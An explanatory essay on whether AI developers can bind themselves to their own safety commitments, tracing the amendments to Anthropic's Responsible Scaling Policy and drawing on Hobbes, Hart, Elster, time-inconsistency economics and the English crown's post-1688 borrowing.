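# Whether an AI developer can bind itself: ceilings, ratchets and the enforcement of its own commitments

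## What it means for a commitment to bind

Companies that build advanced AI systems sometimes adopt rules that limit their own conduct, such as a promise not to train or release a model beyond some level of danger. In September 2023 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, published a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in which it promised to pause further development of its models or delay their release if its safeguards fell behind their capabilities (Anthropic, 2023). On 24 February 2026 the company replaced the policy with a third version that no longer contains this general promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps narrower promises to delay, one of which lasts only while the company believes it has a significant lead over its competitors. The earlier policy gave no court, regulator or contract partner a say in such a change.

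### What developers promise, and why

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains models at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are the best-known examples. Training produces a model and takes a great deal of computing power. Deployment is the model's use, whether by customers or by the company's own staff. Promises usually cover both stages, because a model can do harm before anyone releases it. For example, thieves might steal its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and run it without the developer's safeguards.

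A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its most capable models. Anthropic's RSP was the first. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, counts eleven other companies that have since adopted something similar. OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. In 2023 Anthropic used "catastrophic" to mean thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model directly caused and that would not have happened without it.

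The early frameworks consisted largely of if-then commitments, which Holden Karnofsky explained in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. Under such a commitment, if a model has a specified dangerous capability, the developer must have specified protections in place and must delay its work if they are not ready. His main example is a model that could talk a novice through building a chemical or biological weapon. The developer may deploy such a model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. Part of the rule's appeal is that people can agree on it even if they disagree about how soon such a model will exist.

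A firm that restricts itself gives up freedom for benefits that are not obvious. In the post announcing the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) recalled hoping that a written requirement would push its staff to finish safeguards in time, since launches would depend on them. It also hoped that other companies might copy the policy and that lawmakers might draw on the copies. Anthropic thought that when a model reached a danger threshold, it could take the evidence to governments and rivals. It expected that no single company could supply the protections needed for the most dangerous future models, and it hoped that governments would be ready to help by then.

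Most of this works without an unbreakable promise, as Karnofsky argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's. In his account, staff feel pressure because it is embarrassing for a company to fall short in public of a standard it has itself linked to safety. A large voluntary pause was never one of his core goals.

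But other people also act on promises. In the discussion of Karnofsky's post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter wrote that people had relied on the pause promise, even in choosing their careers. Karnofsky answered that there was probably some truth in this, though he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. Someone who takes a job at a company because it has promised to stop at a certain level of danger has a stake in whether the company would keep that promise if its leaders changed their minds, as does a legislator who decides because of the promise that a law can wait.

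### The parts of a commitment

A *ceiling* is an upper limit on what a developer may do, such as a level of risk or capability beyond which it must not train or release a model. Anthropic's 2023 policy set two ceilings for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. The company could not train such a model until it had strong security against theft in place, and could not deploy one until expert testers had tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it.

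Under a *ratchet*, a developer may strengthen its protections but not weaken them, just as parents might be allowed to pay money into a child's trust fund but never take any out. In the 2026 policy, Anthropic makes this kind of promise about models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It undertakes to maintain "equally or more robust measures over time".

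The value of a ratchet depends on who holds the *release power*, the power to lawfully amend, waive or end the commitment. The United States Congress holds it over the federal debt limit, which it set by passing a law and can raise by passing another. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy) propose changes to the policy. The board of directors approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees that elects a majority of the directors. The policy entitles the trustees to be heard on changes but does not give them a veto.

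The *trigger* is the condition that brings a limit into force. If a trust fund opens on a child's twenty-fifth birthday, the birthday is the trigger, and its date is easy to establish. Triggers for AI models are much harder to establish. In 2023 Anthropic committed to testing its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a rough measure of the computing power used to train a model that also accounts for better training methods. It intended the tests to give early warning, with a safety margin of a further sixfold increase in effective compute. By 2026 it reported that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either.

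An *escape clause* is a term in a commitment that permits departure from it in stated circumstances. A speed limiter that gives way when the driver floors the pedal works the same way. Unlike a release power, an escape clause leaves the text unchanged, because the commitment already sets out when it does not apply. Such clauses can be narrow or wide. Anthropic's first policy allowed a substantial loosening in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state's reckless AI development being about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund note that the condition in the second version was much easier to meet, because another developer had only to pass, or be about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

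The last is the *outside enforcer*, meaning a court, regulator, attorney general or contract partner that can penalize the committed party or give it a binding order. If a trustee spends a child's trust fund on himself, the child can ask a court to make him repay it. An outsider who can only observe and criticize has less power. Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, and in some circumstances it must let independent reviewers read a fuller version and publish their criticism. A harsh review might embarrass the company, but the policy gives the reviewers no power to fine it or halt a release.

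### Structurally binding commitments and live choices

A commitment is *structurally binding* when the party that made it cannot lift it alone and someone else can enforce it. A *live choice* is a commitment that holds only as long as the party that made it keeps choosing to honor it.

The definition of a binding commitment has two parts, and a promise can satisfy one without the other. A shop that advertises a thirty-day returns policy may have to honour it for goods already sold, but the owner can end the policy for future sales at any time. After a relative dies, nobody can release you from a promise you made to them, but no court is likely to enforce it.

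Each half also comes in degrees. A man who privately resolves to stop smoking can drop the resolution freely. If he tells his friends, he will have to explain himself. If he hands one of them a thousand pounds to give away should he smoke again, he needs that friend's cooperation to get out of it, which a soft-hearted friend may give. Company promises vary in a similar way. A duty to consult a trust before changing a policy slows the company down and warns people who may object. A duty to obtain the trust's consent constrains the company more, if the trustees are willing to refuse. Even when a company cannot change a law by itself, it can lobby the legislature to amend it.

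How firmly a promise is worded is a separate matter. Anthropic's 2023 policy describes the pause in one place as something the scheme "implies" and states in another, "We commit to pause training". Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement to the British government, presented the commitment to pause as perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The board could amend the policy throughout. Karnofsky acknowledges that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and he holds the company responsible for that impression. One of his critics on LessWrong goes further and argues that a company has not committed to pausing at all if it can change the commitment at any time. Both agree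 that Anthropic could release itself from the promise, but they disagree about whether such a promise counted as a commitment and what the company owed to people who had taken it for something firmer.

A commitment can affect what a company does even if the company remains free to break it. Williams and Freund think that the pause promise raised the reputational stakes of releasing a model without adequate protections, since doing so would have drawn scrutiny from the public and possibly regulators. They also thought it unlikely that Anthropic would actually pause. A company can also use its freedom to do more than its policy requires. In its public record of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) states that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks fit, even where the RSP does not require it. Karnofsky argues that a rigid commitment makes it harder to do the wrong thing only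 if the people who wrote it foresaw the future well enough. Otherwise, it makes it harder to do the right thing, and staff may end up satisfying the letter of a rule that no longer serves safety.

### Four questions to put to any limit

To place a commitment between these two extremes, it helps to ask who can lift the limit, who can enforce it, what the consequences of a breach are, and who decides that the limit has been reached. To see how the answers work together, suppose a man who gambles too much asks his local casino to bar him.

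If a gambler who has asked a casino to bar him can go to the manager a week later and withdraw the request, he can release himself, and the bar lasts only as long as his resolve. If he has signed a five-year form that nobody can cancel early, changing his mind during that time has no effect. A middle version lets him come back early only if the manager agrees. This adds little protection if the manager also wants him back, which is likely because the casino earns money when he returns.

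The staff at the door have to enforce the commitment, and they have the same reason to look away. They will check more carefully if a gambling regulator can fine the casino for letting him in, provided the fine is large enough. Fifty pounds will not deter a casino that expects to win thousands from him. The size of the penalty matters for the man too. If he is only walked back to the street, he risks a wasted evening, but a rule that he forfeits anything he wins gives him much less reason to sneak in.

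If a gambler asks a casino to keep him out, the staff can easily tell whether he has come in. If he asks them to stop him "once I am losing too much", someone must decide during play how much is too much, and if he decides, the limit will move with his mood. Limits on AI models tend to depend on this kind of judgement. Under Anthropic's 2026 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what that means for development and release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. Williams and Freund report that one of Anthropic's own arguments for rewriting its earlier policy was that the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would have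 required very costly protections or even a pause.

A good answer to one question does not make up for a bad answer to another. For example, heavy fines on the casino achieve nothing if the man can cancel his ban on his way in.

The comparison with a gambler leaves out rivals. A gambler who stays at home benefits whatever other gamblers do. Anthropic argued in 2026 that AI development is different, because if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace and the world may end up less safe. A developer may therefore want to abandon a limit for what it regards as safety reasons, and outsiders will find these hard to tell apart from commercial ones.

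Developers have tried to limit themselves by publishing safety policies and by signing contracts with investors, partners and customers that restrict what they may do. Anthropic has given a trust special shares that can elect directors, and OpenAI has a charitable purpose that state attorneys general can enforce. Both arrangements involve a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Some laws now also hold developers to promises they wrote themselves. The natural comparison is a legal limit that applies whatever the developer prefers.

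## When an actor can bind itself

According to an old argument, nobody can bind himself. Thomas Hobbes gave it its best-known form in *Of Common-Wealth*, the second part of his *Leviathan* (1651), where he explains why a sovereign is not subject to the civil law. A sovereign, whether one man or an assembly, makes the laws and can repeal any that trouble him. Hobbes concludes that he was never bound by them, because "he is free, that can be free when he will". The same reasoning applies to everyone else, since whoever can bind can also release, and a person bound only to himself is therefore not bound.

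A second rule forbidding repeal of the first does not solve the problem, because somebody must have the power to repeal the second. If the sovereign has it, he can repeal both rules in turn, and further rules of the same kind will not stop him. If someone else has it, that person now controls the sovereign, and nothing yet controls that person. Hobbes reasons this way about Parliament, arguing that anyone with the right to dissolve it also has the right to control it, and so to control whatever it tries to control.

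An actor can also escape its own rule without repealing it, by controlling how it is interpreted. All laws need interpretation, and Hobbes holds that only the sovereign may appoint the interpreters, since a crafty interpreter could otherwise give a law a meaning contrary to the sovereign's and become the real legislator. Similarly, someone who decides what his own promise means can do as he likes without changing its wording.

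### Whether a parliament can bind its successors

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart answered part of this argument in *The Concept of Law* (1961). If laws are orders that a superior gives to inferiors, it is hard to see how lawmakers could be subject to the laws they make. In the chapter *The Variety of Laws*, Hart suggests comparing legislation with a promise instead. When I promise you something, my words bind me because rules I did not make give them that effect. We need not imagine two people inside me, one giving orders to the other. In the same way, a statute can impose duties on the legislators who voted for it.

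Legislators can be subject to a law while it lasts, but they may still be able to repeal it. A promise is harder to escape because the person who received it has a claim to its performance. Hart concedes that there is usually no such person when legislators pass a statute. He finds a closer parallel in an owner who declares that he now holds his property in trust for others.

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a later chapter of the same book, Hart takes up the harder problem of whether a parliament can bind its successors. English courts accept that it cannot, so each Parliament may repeal anything an earlier one enacted. Hart denies that this follows from the idea of a sovereign legislature, as older theorists thought, because "omnipotent" has two meanings. A legislature might have the same complete power at every moment, and so never be able to reduce it, or its power might extend to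 limiting itself irrevocably, which it could do only once. He illustrates the difference with a God who cannot give up his omnipotence and a God who can. Both kinds of power are logically possible, and which kind Parliament has is a question of fact about the rule that people accept as the test of valid law.

Hart then considers a statute that fixes a minimum wage for engineers. A ban on repealing it would have no effect under the present rule. But the statute could instead provide that no bill on engineers' pay can become law unless the Engineers' Union confirms it, and that Parliament can repeal this provision only with the union's agreement. The practical result may be much the same as if a ban on repeal had worked, but Parliament would have changed who must agree to a law on engineers' pay, rather than putting the topic beyond the reach of legislation.

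The argument that such a statute is valid proceeds in small steps. Perhaps Parliament could permanently abolish the House of Lords, or even abolish itself and transfer all its powers to the Manchester Corporation, the city's local government. If it can give away all its powers, it is hard to say why it could not give some of them to a body made up of itself and the union. Hart thinks that none of these steps is clearly right or wrong. A court would have to decide, and it might gain the authority to do so only afterwards, when people accepted its decision.

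Hart answers Hobbes's logic well, but his answer doesn't guarantee that a commitment will hold. The regress ends wherever enough other people, such as judges and officials, would treat an actor's attempt to release itself as invalid. No wording can prevent the release if they would go along with it.

### Ulysses and his crew

Hobbes speaks of a man who is bound *only* to himself, which leaves room for a more practical reply. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain by giving up options or by handing control of them to others. An army that burns the bridge behind it can no longer retreat, and an enemy who sees the smoke knows that the army will have to fight. Schelling also pointed out that the law gives corporations a right to be sued. Without that right, a company would have trouble borrowing money, because lenders would have only its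 word instead of a claim that a court would enforce and the company could not cancel.

The best-known study of such devices is by the social theorist Jon Elster. In its opening chapter, *Ulysses Revisited*, he says that people restrict their own choices to protect themselves against passion, changes in their preferences and time inconsistency. They may remove an option, attach a penalty to it, delay it, or keep themselves from learning that it exists. Willpower is a less secure basis for a commitment, at least on the usual theory of rational choice. McClennen (1993), in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, points out that this theory treats a rule as a mere maxim, so it has difficulty explaining why a rational person would follow a rule that no longer served their ends.

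In Homer's story, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he orders his crew to tie him to the mast and to tie him tighter if he begs for release. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, a lecture on the politics of self-binding, asks how the crew know which Ulysses to trust. Both orders come from their captain, and sailors normally obey the most recent one. The arrangement works because the crew have a reason to prefer the earlier order and can ignore the later one. But it would harm them if Ulysses were shouting to warn them of a rock ahead.

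Elster himself came to doubt how far the story of Ulysses applies to societies. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he writes that he changed his mind because of a remark by the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster thinks Seip overstated the point, but finds it more accurate than the common view that a constitution is mainly a way for a people to bind itself against its own future mistakes. He adds that Ulysses also constrained others, by putting wax in his rowers' ears.

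The doubt applies to any organization whose members change or disagree. If the founders of a charity make its purpose unalterable, they mostly restrict trustees who have not yet joined. This restriction is easier to understand, because people can bind others more easily than themselves, but it raises the question of what entitles the founders to impose it. The thesis *Ulysses Rebound* considers two objections to the idea that a constitution is a commitment, namely that it does not really bind and that it binds other people. It replies to both that commitment depends less on the individual agent than critics suppose, since whether someone is committed is often outside his control. This answers the first objection reasonably well, but it does not settle whether the people who are bound ought to be.

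### Promises that are best to make and not best to keep

Ulysses needs to be tied to the mast because the Sirens' song will change what he wants. Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that a government can need to bind itself even if its aims never change and it understands the economy perfectly. Until then, according to the survey *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy*, discretion seemed at least as good as any rule, because a policymaker with discretion could always choose the policy the rule would have required.

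"Rules Rather than Discretion" gives the example of a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses, but where expensive levees would be worth building once houses existed. The government would like to announce that it will never build levees. If people believed this, they would live elsewhere, and the government would never have to leave any houses unprotected. But people can see that the government will prefer to protect the houses once they exist, so they build there and the government builds the levees. Patents have a similar structure. The prospect of a patent encourages people to work on an invention, but once the invention exists, society would do better to let everyone use it freely.

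The general form needs only two periods. Call the government's policies π₁ and π₂, people's decisions x₁ and x₂, and social welfare S, which depends on all four. People make the decision x₁ in the first period, but it depends partly on what they expect π₂ to be. A government that settles both policies in advance takes into account how π₂ will affect x₁. A government that waits until the second period finds that x₁ has already happened, so it ignores this part of the calculation:

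(∂x₁/∂π₂) × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂x₁)

The first factor measures how much people's early decisions respond to the later policy. The bracketed term measures how much those decisions affect welfare, both directly and through what people do next. Unless one of the two is zero, the best policy to announce differs from the best policy to carry out. Economists call this *time inconsistency*.

Kydland and Prescott apply the idea to inflation. In their model, unemployment is u = λ(xᵉ − x) + u\*, where x is inflation, xᵉ is expected inflation, u\* is the natural rate of unemployment and λ is a positive constant. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the natural rate is 5 per cent. If people expect no inflation and the government produces 4 per cent, unemployment falls to 3 per cent. But people who understand the government's motives will expect inflation, and they will raise their forecasts until the government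 no longer thinks lower unemployment is worth the extra inflation needed to surprise them. If that happens at 4 per cent, the country has 4 per cent inflation and 5 per cent unemployment, the same unemployment it would have had with stable prices.

In Kydland and Prescott's account, the problem arises even when policymakers consider the whole future at every step. People make decisions based on what they expect a later policymaker to do, and nothing makes that policymaker take account of how his choice, because it was foreseen, affected those decisions. The result also doesn't depend on a greedy government or a divided society. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that the problem arises even if all households have identical tastes. The background paper for the economics Nobel Prize (2004), which Kydland and Prescott shared, describes it as a feature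 of many policy decisions, including the choice of tax rates. Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues, in *Monetary Policy without Commitment*, a forthcoming paper, calculate that in their model economy welfare is much lower under a central bank that cannot commit than under one that targets inflation.

### The cheapest way out

Time inconsistency explains why someone might want to escape a promise he was right to make. Whether he does depends on how much he would lose by escaping it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company has promised to stop some activity when a certain limit is reached. At that point, continuing is worth 100 to the company. If it openly breaks its rule, it will lose 60 through penalties and lost goodwill. If it amends the rule first and then continues lawfully, it will lose only 10, mostly through criticism.

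The company gains nothing by stopping, 40 by open breach and 90 by amendment, so it amends. If continuing were worth only 30, it would still amend, for a gain of 20. It keeps the rule only when continuing is worth less than 10, the loss it takes by amending. The rule is only as strong as the smallest loss the company can take to get around it, so raising the penalty for breach above 60 does not help while the company can still amend.

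| Arrangement | Cost of open breach | Cost of amendment | The rule holds if continuing is worth less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| Heavier penalty for breach | 600 | 10 | 10 |
| Slower, more public amendment | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Independent body refuses all amendments | 60 | Not available | 60 |
| Independent body refuses, heavier penalty | 600 | Not available | 600 |

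Suppose an independent body must consent to any amendment, like the union in Hart's example, and that it refuses. The rule now holds whenever continuing is worth less than 60 to the company, which is six times the previous threshold. But here continuing is worth 100, so the company still gains 40 by openly breaching the rule. It stops only if the penalty for a breach is raised above 100 as well. Heavier penalties are useful once consent is required, because the company can no longer avoid them by amending the rule.

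The figure of 60 also depends on the body being independent in practice. If the company would lose 15 by replacing the members with more agreeable ones, and then the usual 10 by amending the rule, the rule holds only up to 25. If the company can itself decide that the limit has not been reached, and expects to lose 5 in embarrassment by doing so, the rule holds only up to 5, whatever the body thinks about amendments. Anyone assessing a commitment therefore has to look for every way out of it, including those the text does not mention.

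Nobody knows these costs exactly, and a body that usually keeps its commitments may sometimes break one. Schaumburg and Tambalotti (2003), in *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy*, model this as quasi-commitment. Their central bank makes the best plan it can, but at any time there is a fixed chance that it will abandon the plan. Full commitment and complete discretion are then the two ends of a scale. The fixed chance is a simplification, and for some purposes a serious one, because large temptations are usually harder to resist than small ones.

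### How the English crown became a better borrower

The kings of seventeenth-century England could easily get out of their debts. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) describes how the Stuart kings raised loans by threat and repaid them late. In 1617 James I borrowed almost £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. When the loan fell due, he paid the interest but refused to return the principal and demanded a renewal. The crown later cut the rate to 8 per cent but did not pay the interest, and the lenders did not get their money back until 1628. They could expect little help from the courts, because the king could issue proclamations, his Star Chamber could overrule judgments against him, and the crown dismissed two chief justices who had ruled against it. In 1672 Charles II suspended payment on more than £1 million of debt.

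After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, in which Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary, the crown needed Parliament's assent to change the terms of a loan. Parliament represented people with wealth, so those who stood to lose from a default could now veto it. The crown also lost other ways to escape its commitments. It could no longer legislate alone, use its special courts or dismiss judges at will, and it had less independent income, which made it harder to avoid calling Parliament. From the 1690s, Parliament also set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on each new long-term loan. The Bank of England, founded in 1694 by subscribers to a government loan, could not lend to the crown without Parliament's consent.

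Lenders responded quickly, and government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The government paid 14 per cent on its first long-term loans in the early 1690s, between 6 and 8 per cent by the end of that decade, and 3 per cent in the 1730s. It wanted to borrow so much because it was at war with France, but greater demand for loans should have pushed interest rates up. Their fall suggests that lenders thought lending to the government had become less risky.

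The evidence is limited because it compares one country before and after a revolution that changed many things at once. North and Weingast warn that their figures come from varied sources and show only broad trends. They also cite research suggesting that royal finance had already improved under the later Stuarts. They reply that nothing before 1688 would lead us to expect such a large and rapid change. That seems fair, but it does not establish which of the new arrangements caused the change.

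The settlement suggests an answer to Hobbes's regress, the problem of who controls Parliament if Parliament controls the king. North and Weingast say that Parliament's motives were no more lofty than the crown's, but that no single body could act alone. Only the crown could propose spending, only Parliament could authorize it, and independent judges constrained both. Each party also had reasons to keep the bargain. The king got enough tax revenue to fight his war, and he knew that Parliament's side had already removed two kings. Parliament and the king together could still have rewritten everything. Creditors were protected because the two would have had to agree, and because many members of Parliament would have been voting to take money from themselves or their friends.

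This was less clearly a case of self-binding, because William accepted limits that other people had drawn up, as part of a deal that gave him the throne. The deal fits Seip's claim that people in politics try only to bind others.

### When reputation is enough

A king who wants to borrow again has a reason to repay even if no court can make him. This can support a promise without any outside enforcer, and the condition under which it does so is simple. Let *v* be the value, in each future period, of being trusted. Let *d* be the weight that the promisor gives to the next period compared with this one, somewhere between 0 and 1. If he keeps his promise, the trust that he preserves is worth *dv* next period, *d²v* in the period after that, and so on, which adds up to *dv*/(1 − *d*). If he breaks it, he makes a one-off gain *g* and nobody trusts him again. He therefore keeps his promise if

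*g* ≤ *d*/(1 − *d*) × *v*

Suppose trust is worth 10 per period to the promisor. With *d* at 0.9, concern for its reputation deters it from breaking its promise for one-off gains of up to 90. With *d* at 0.5, the limit falls to 10, because the promisor cares less about losing the same reputation.

The formula also holds only if others notice the breach and never forgive it. If they forgive after three periods, the limit at *d* = 0.9 drops from 90 to about 24. Amending a rule can harm an actor less than breaking it, partly because an actor who amends openly and gives plausible reasons may lose less trust.

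North and Weingast found that rulers very rarely became credible through responsible behaviour alone. Wars put their survival at risk, and a king who may lose his throne this year gives little weight to loans he might want in ten years. Reputation also failed when a ruler found another source of money. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews after Italian merchants had begun to lend on a larger scale. In the formula, war lowers *d* and a new lender lowers *v*.

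Belief in a short, decisive race has an effect like that of war. Suppose two firms compete for a market that one of them will soon take entirely, and each thinks that trust will be worthless once the race is over. A firm that would otherwise weigh the next period at 0.9, but sees a 40 per cent chance that the race will end before then, has an effective *d* of 0.54. Concern for its reputation now deters it from breaking a promise only if the gain is below about 12, rather than 90. That gain has probably also grown, because a small lead may decide the race. The belief has this effect even if it is false, but the effect is weaker on a firm that expects to need partners, customers or a friendly government after it has won.

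North and Weingast conclude that institutions should complement reputation rather than replace it. Reputation may be enough in ordinary times, but vetoes and courts matter most when whoever made the promise has stopped caring about the future.

### The price of rigidity

In the chapter on constitutions in *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster quotes Spinoza, who admired Persian laws that not even the king could repeal. Spinoza's source is the sixth chapter of the Book of Daniel, in which jealous officials persuade King Darius to sign a decree against praying to anyone but him for thirty days, knowing that Daniel will go on praying to God. The king spends a day looking for a way to save Daniel, finds none, and has to send him to the lions. The decree binds the king, but it benefits only the officials who drafted it, and only for one night.

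Anyone who writes a rule has to guess what the future will be like. This is the main argument for discretion. Time inconsistency does not refute it, but is a reason to limit discretion that has to be weighed against it. Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe study a central bank that could use some discretion well, because it knows more about the economy than the public does, but is also tempted to create surprise inflation. They find that the bank should have less discretion the stronger the temptation is, and none if it is strong enough. In less severe cases, the best arrangement is a legal ceiling on inflation, with the bank free to choose any rate below it. The ceiling restricts the bank only in the direction in which it is likely to abuse its freedom, and otherwise lets it use what it knows.

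The political economist Susanne Lohmann proposed an escape clause in 1992. In her model, a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. It keeps the right to dismiss him, but incurs a penalty if it does so. In normal times the penalty outweighs the benefit of dismissal, so the banker keeps inflation low. After an extreme shock the benefit would be greater, and the banker anticipates this and relaxes his policy enough to keep his job. The penalty has to be large enough to deter everyday interference but small enough to permit it in a real emergency.

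In the earlier example, a company might set the cost of amending its rule at 50. If everyday temptations are worth 20 and a rare emergency makes departure worth 200, the company will keep the rule in ordinary times and amend it in the emergency. But this works only if large gains to the company are a sign of a real emergency. A rule against polluting a river should perhaps yield if the factory is making medicine during an epidemic, but not because the price of the factory's product has trebled. The company may gain 200 in both cases, so with a fixed cost of 50 it would amend the rule in both. Someone has to judge which situation has arisen, and if the company is the judge, it has another easy way to escape the rule.

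Requiring someone else's consent does not remove the difficulty, because the other party may also come to prefer release. Suppose that an independent body must consent to any amendment, that breach costs the company 600, and that the body values the restriction at 30. Continuing is worth 100 to the company, and amendment costs it 10. Any payment to the body between 30 and 90 would leave both better off, so they have reason to agree to the amendment, and the company avoids the penalty. A contract has this weakness whenever its parties can change it by agreement. In the flood plain example, even if the government had signed a contract with the local residents not to build levees, both sides would want to cancel it once the houses were there, which would defeat the purpose of the promise.

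Renegotiating is sensible when circumstances have changed and nobody outside the deal suffers. The objection to renegotiating is strongest when a promise protects people who have no say in whether the parties drop it. A veto protects those people best when it is held by someone who shares their losses, as Parliament did with the crown's creditors, or who has a legal duty to them that a court will enforce. Ulysses' crew were suitable guardians partly because wax kept them from hearing the song, which would have made them want to steer for the rocks too.

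An AI developer that promises not to release models above a certain level of danger faces the same choices. If its own board can amend the promise, and the board believes that competition with rival developers will be settled within a few years, future trust may matter little to it, and amending the promise will usually be the easiest way to escape it. Giving an outsider a veto over amendments would prevent this, but it could also hold the developer to a poor guess about what safety would require, which is Karnofsky's objection to rigid commitments. If the outsider is an investor that expects to profit from the same model, it may be as eager to waive the limit as the developer is.

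## Published safety policies that their authors can rewrite

By July 2026 Anthropic had amended its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times. Its board still approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust and needs nobody else's consent. In 2024, Anthropic promised to publish each new version before it took effect. Under version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, Anthropic may publish a new version on the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning.

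| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Promises to pause if safeguards fall behind, with a narrow emergency clause |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Keeps a duty to pause, widens the escape clause, drops fixed tests |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Splits the threshold for AI research in two, drops a promise to define tests for the next level in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrows the security standard |
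| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Removes the general pause promise, adds Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarifies the threshold for AI research and the company's freedom to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Redefines the threshold for AI research again, changes who sees full Risk Reports |

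### How the duty to pause disappeared

The 2023 policy required Anthropic to stop training and work out how serious the risk was if a model set off a warning test before the protections for the next level of danger were ready. If the company found the test too cautious, it could write a new one, amend the policy and resume training. If the model was close to the next level, training could not resume until the company had defined that level and put the protections for it in place. If the model had already passed it, staff would lock down the weights, and senior executives would help decide whether to delete them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Such preparation makes a promise to pause more credible because it reduces the financial strain of keeping it.

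At first, Anthropic also measured the danger of its models against a world without other advanced AI systems. It might relax a model's safeguards if defences against biological attack improved, but not because a competitor had an equally dangerous model. It wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom", in which each developer lowers its standards because the others have. Even in an extreme emergency, it would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments, and it would explain its reasons publicly as far as it could.

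The wider escape clause in the second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. Anthropic reasoned that if the rival already posed a serious risk to the world, it would add little to the danger itself. It promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to press the American government to regulate, but it no longer promised to consult any government first. METR, a non-profit that developed the general idea of such policies with Karnofsky, had suggested a similar clause in 2023. A developer that used it was supposed to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

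Version 2.0 still required Anthropic to pause training if a model needed stronger protection against theft than the company could provide. The pause would cover any model of comparable or greater ability and last until the company could provide that protection. Anthropic might also have to withdraw a model from customers or delete its weights. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could avoid these steps by approving quicker interim measures that gave the same assurance, and Anthropic expected this to be possible in nearly every case.

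Version 2.2 also required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of novices using its models to make biological weapons was low, so it activated a set of safeguards that it called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. These included tighter security for the model weights, as well as separate models, called classifiers, that screen users' requests and the answers they receive.

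In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, so the company no longer had to be able to stop a skilled employee from stealing the weights. Anthropic said that the main danger came from large numbers of people getting around a model's safeguards, and that the few employees capable of theft made little difference to it. Karnofsky recalls that some staff had thought the standard did cover such employees, but he considers protecting against them unrealistic in the time available. Both points may be right, but Anthropic changed the requirement in the same month it had to meet it, and nobody outside the company could have stopped the change.

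Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed the general duty to pause. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic kept its existing protections and weakened only its promises about future ones. The old policy set a high standard that Anthropic could lower if competitors did not keep up. The new one sets a lower standard, which Anthropic promises to raise only if others raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. For example, the old policy would have required Anthropic to protect its most capable models against theft by states. The new one recommends this protection for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not promise to provide it alone.

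### What the current policy still promises

Anthropic's firmest promises in version 3.4 are the ones it makes regardless of what its rivals do. One is a ratchet. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, the company's classifiers must remain at least as robust as the first ones it used for this purpose. If a model could replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons, Anthropic promises at least the same protection across a wider range of uses.

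The ratchet applies to the safeguards, not the remaining risk. If models become better at biology while the classifiers stay the same, Anthropic keeps its promise but the risk still rises. Anthropic also decides for itself whether a new safeguard is as robust as the old one, which is not always simple. A new classifier might stop more known attacks but fewer unfamiliar ones.

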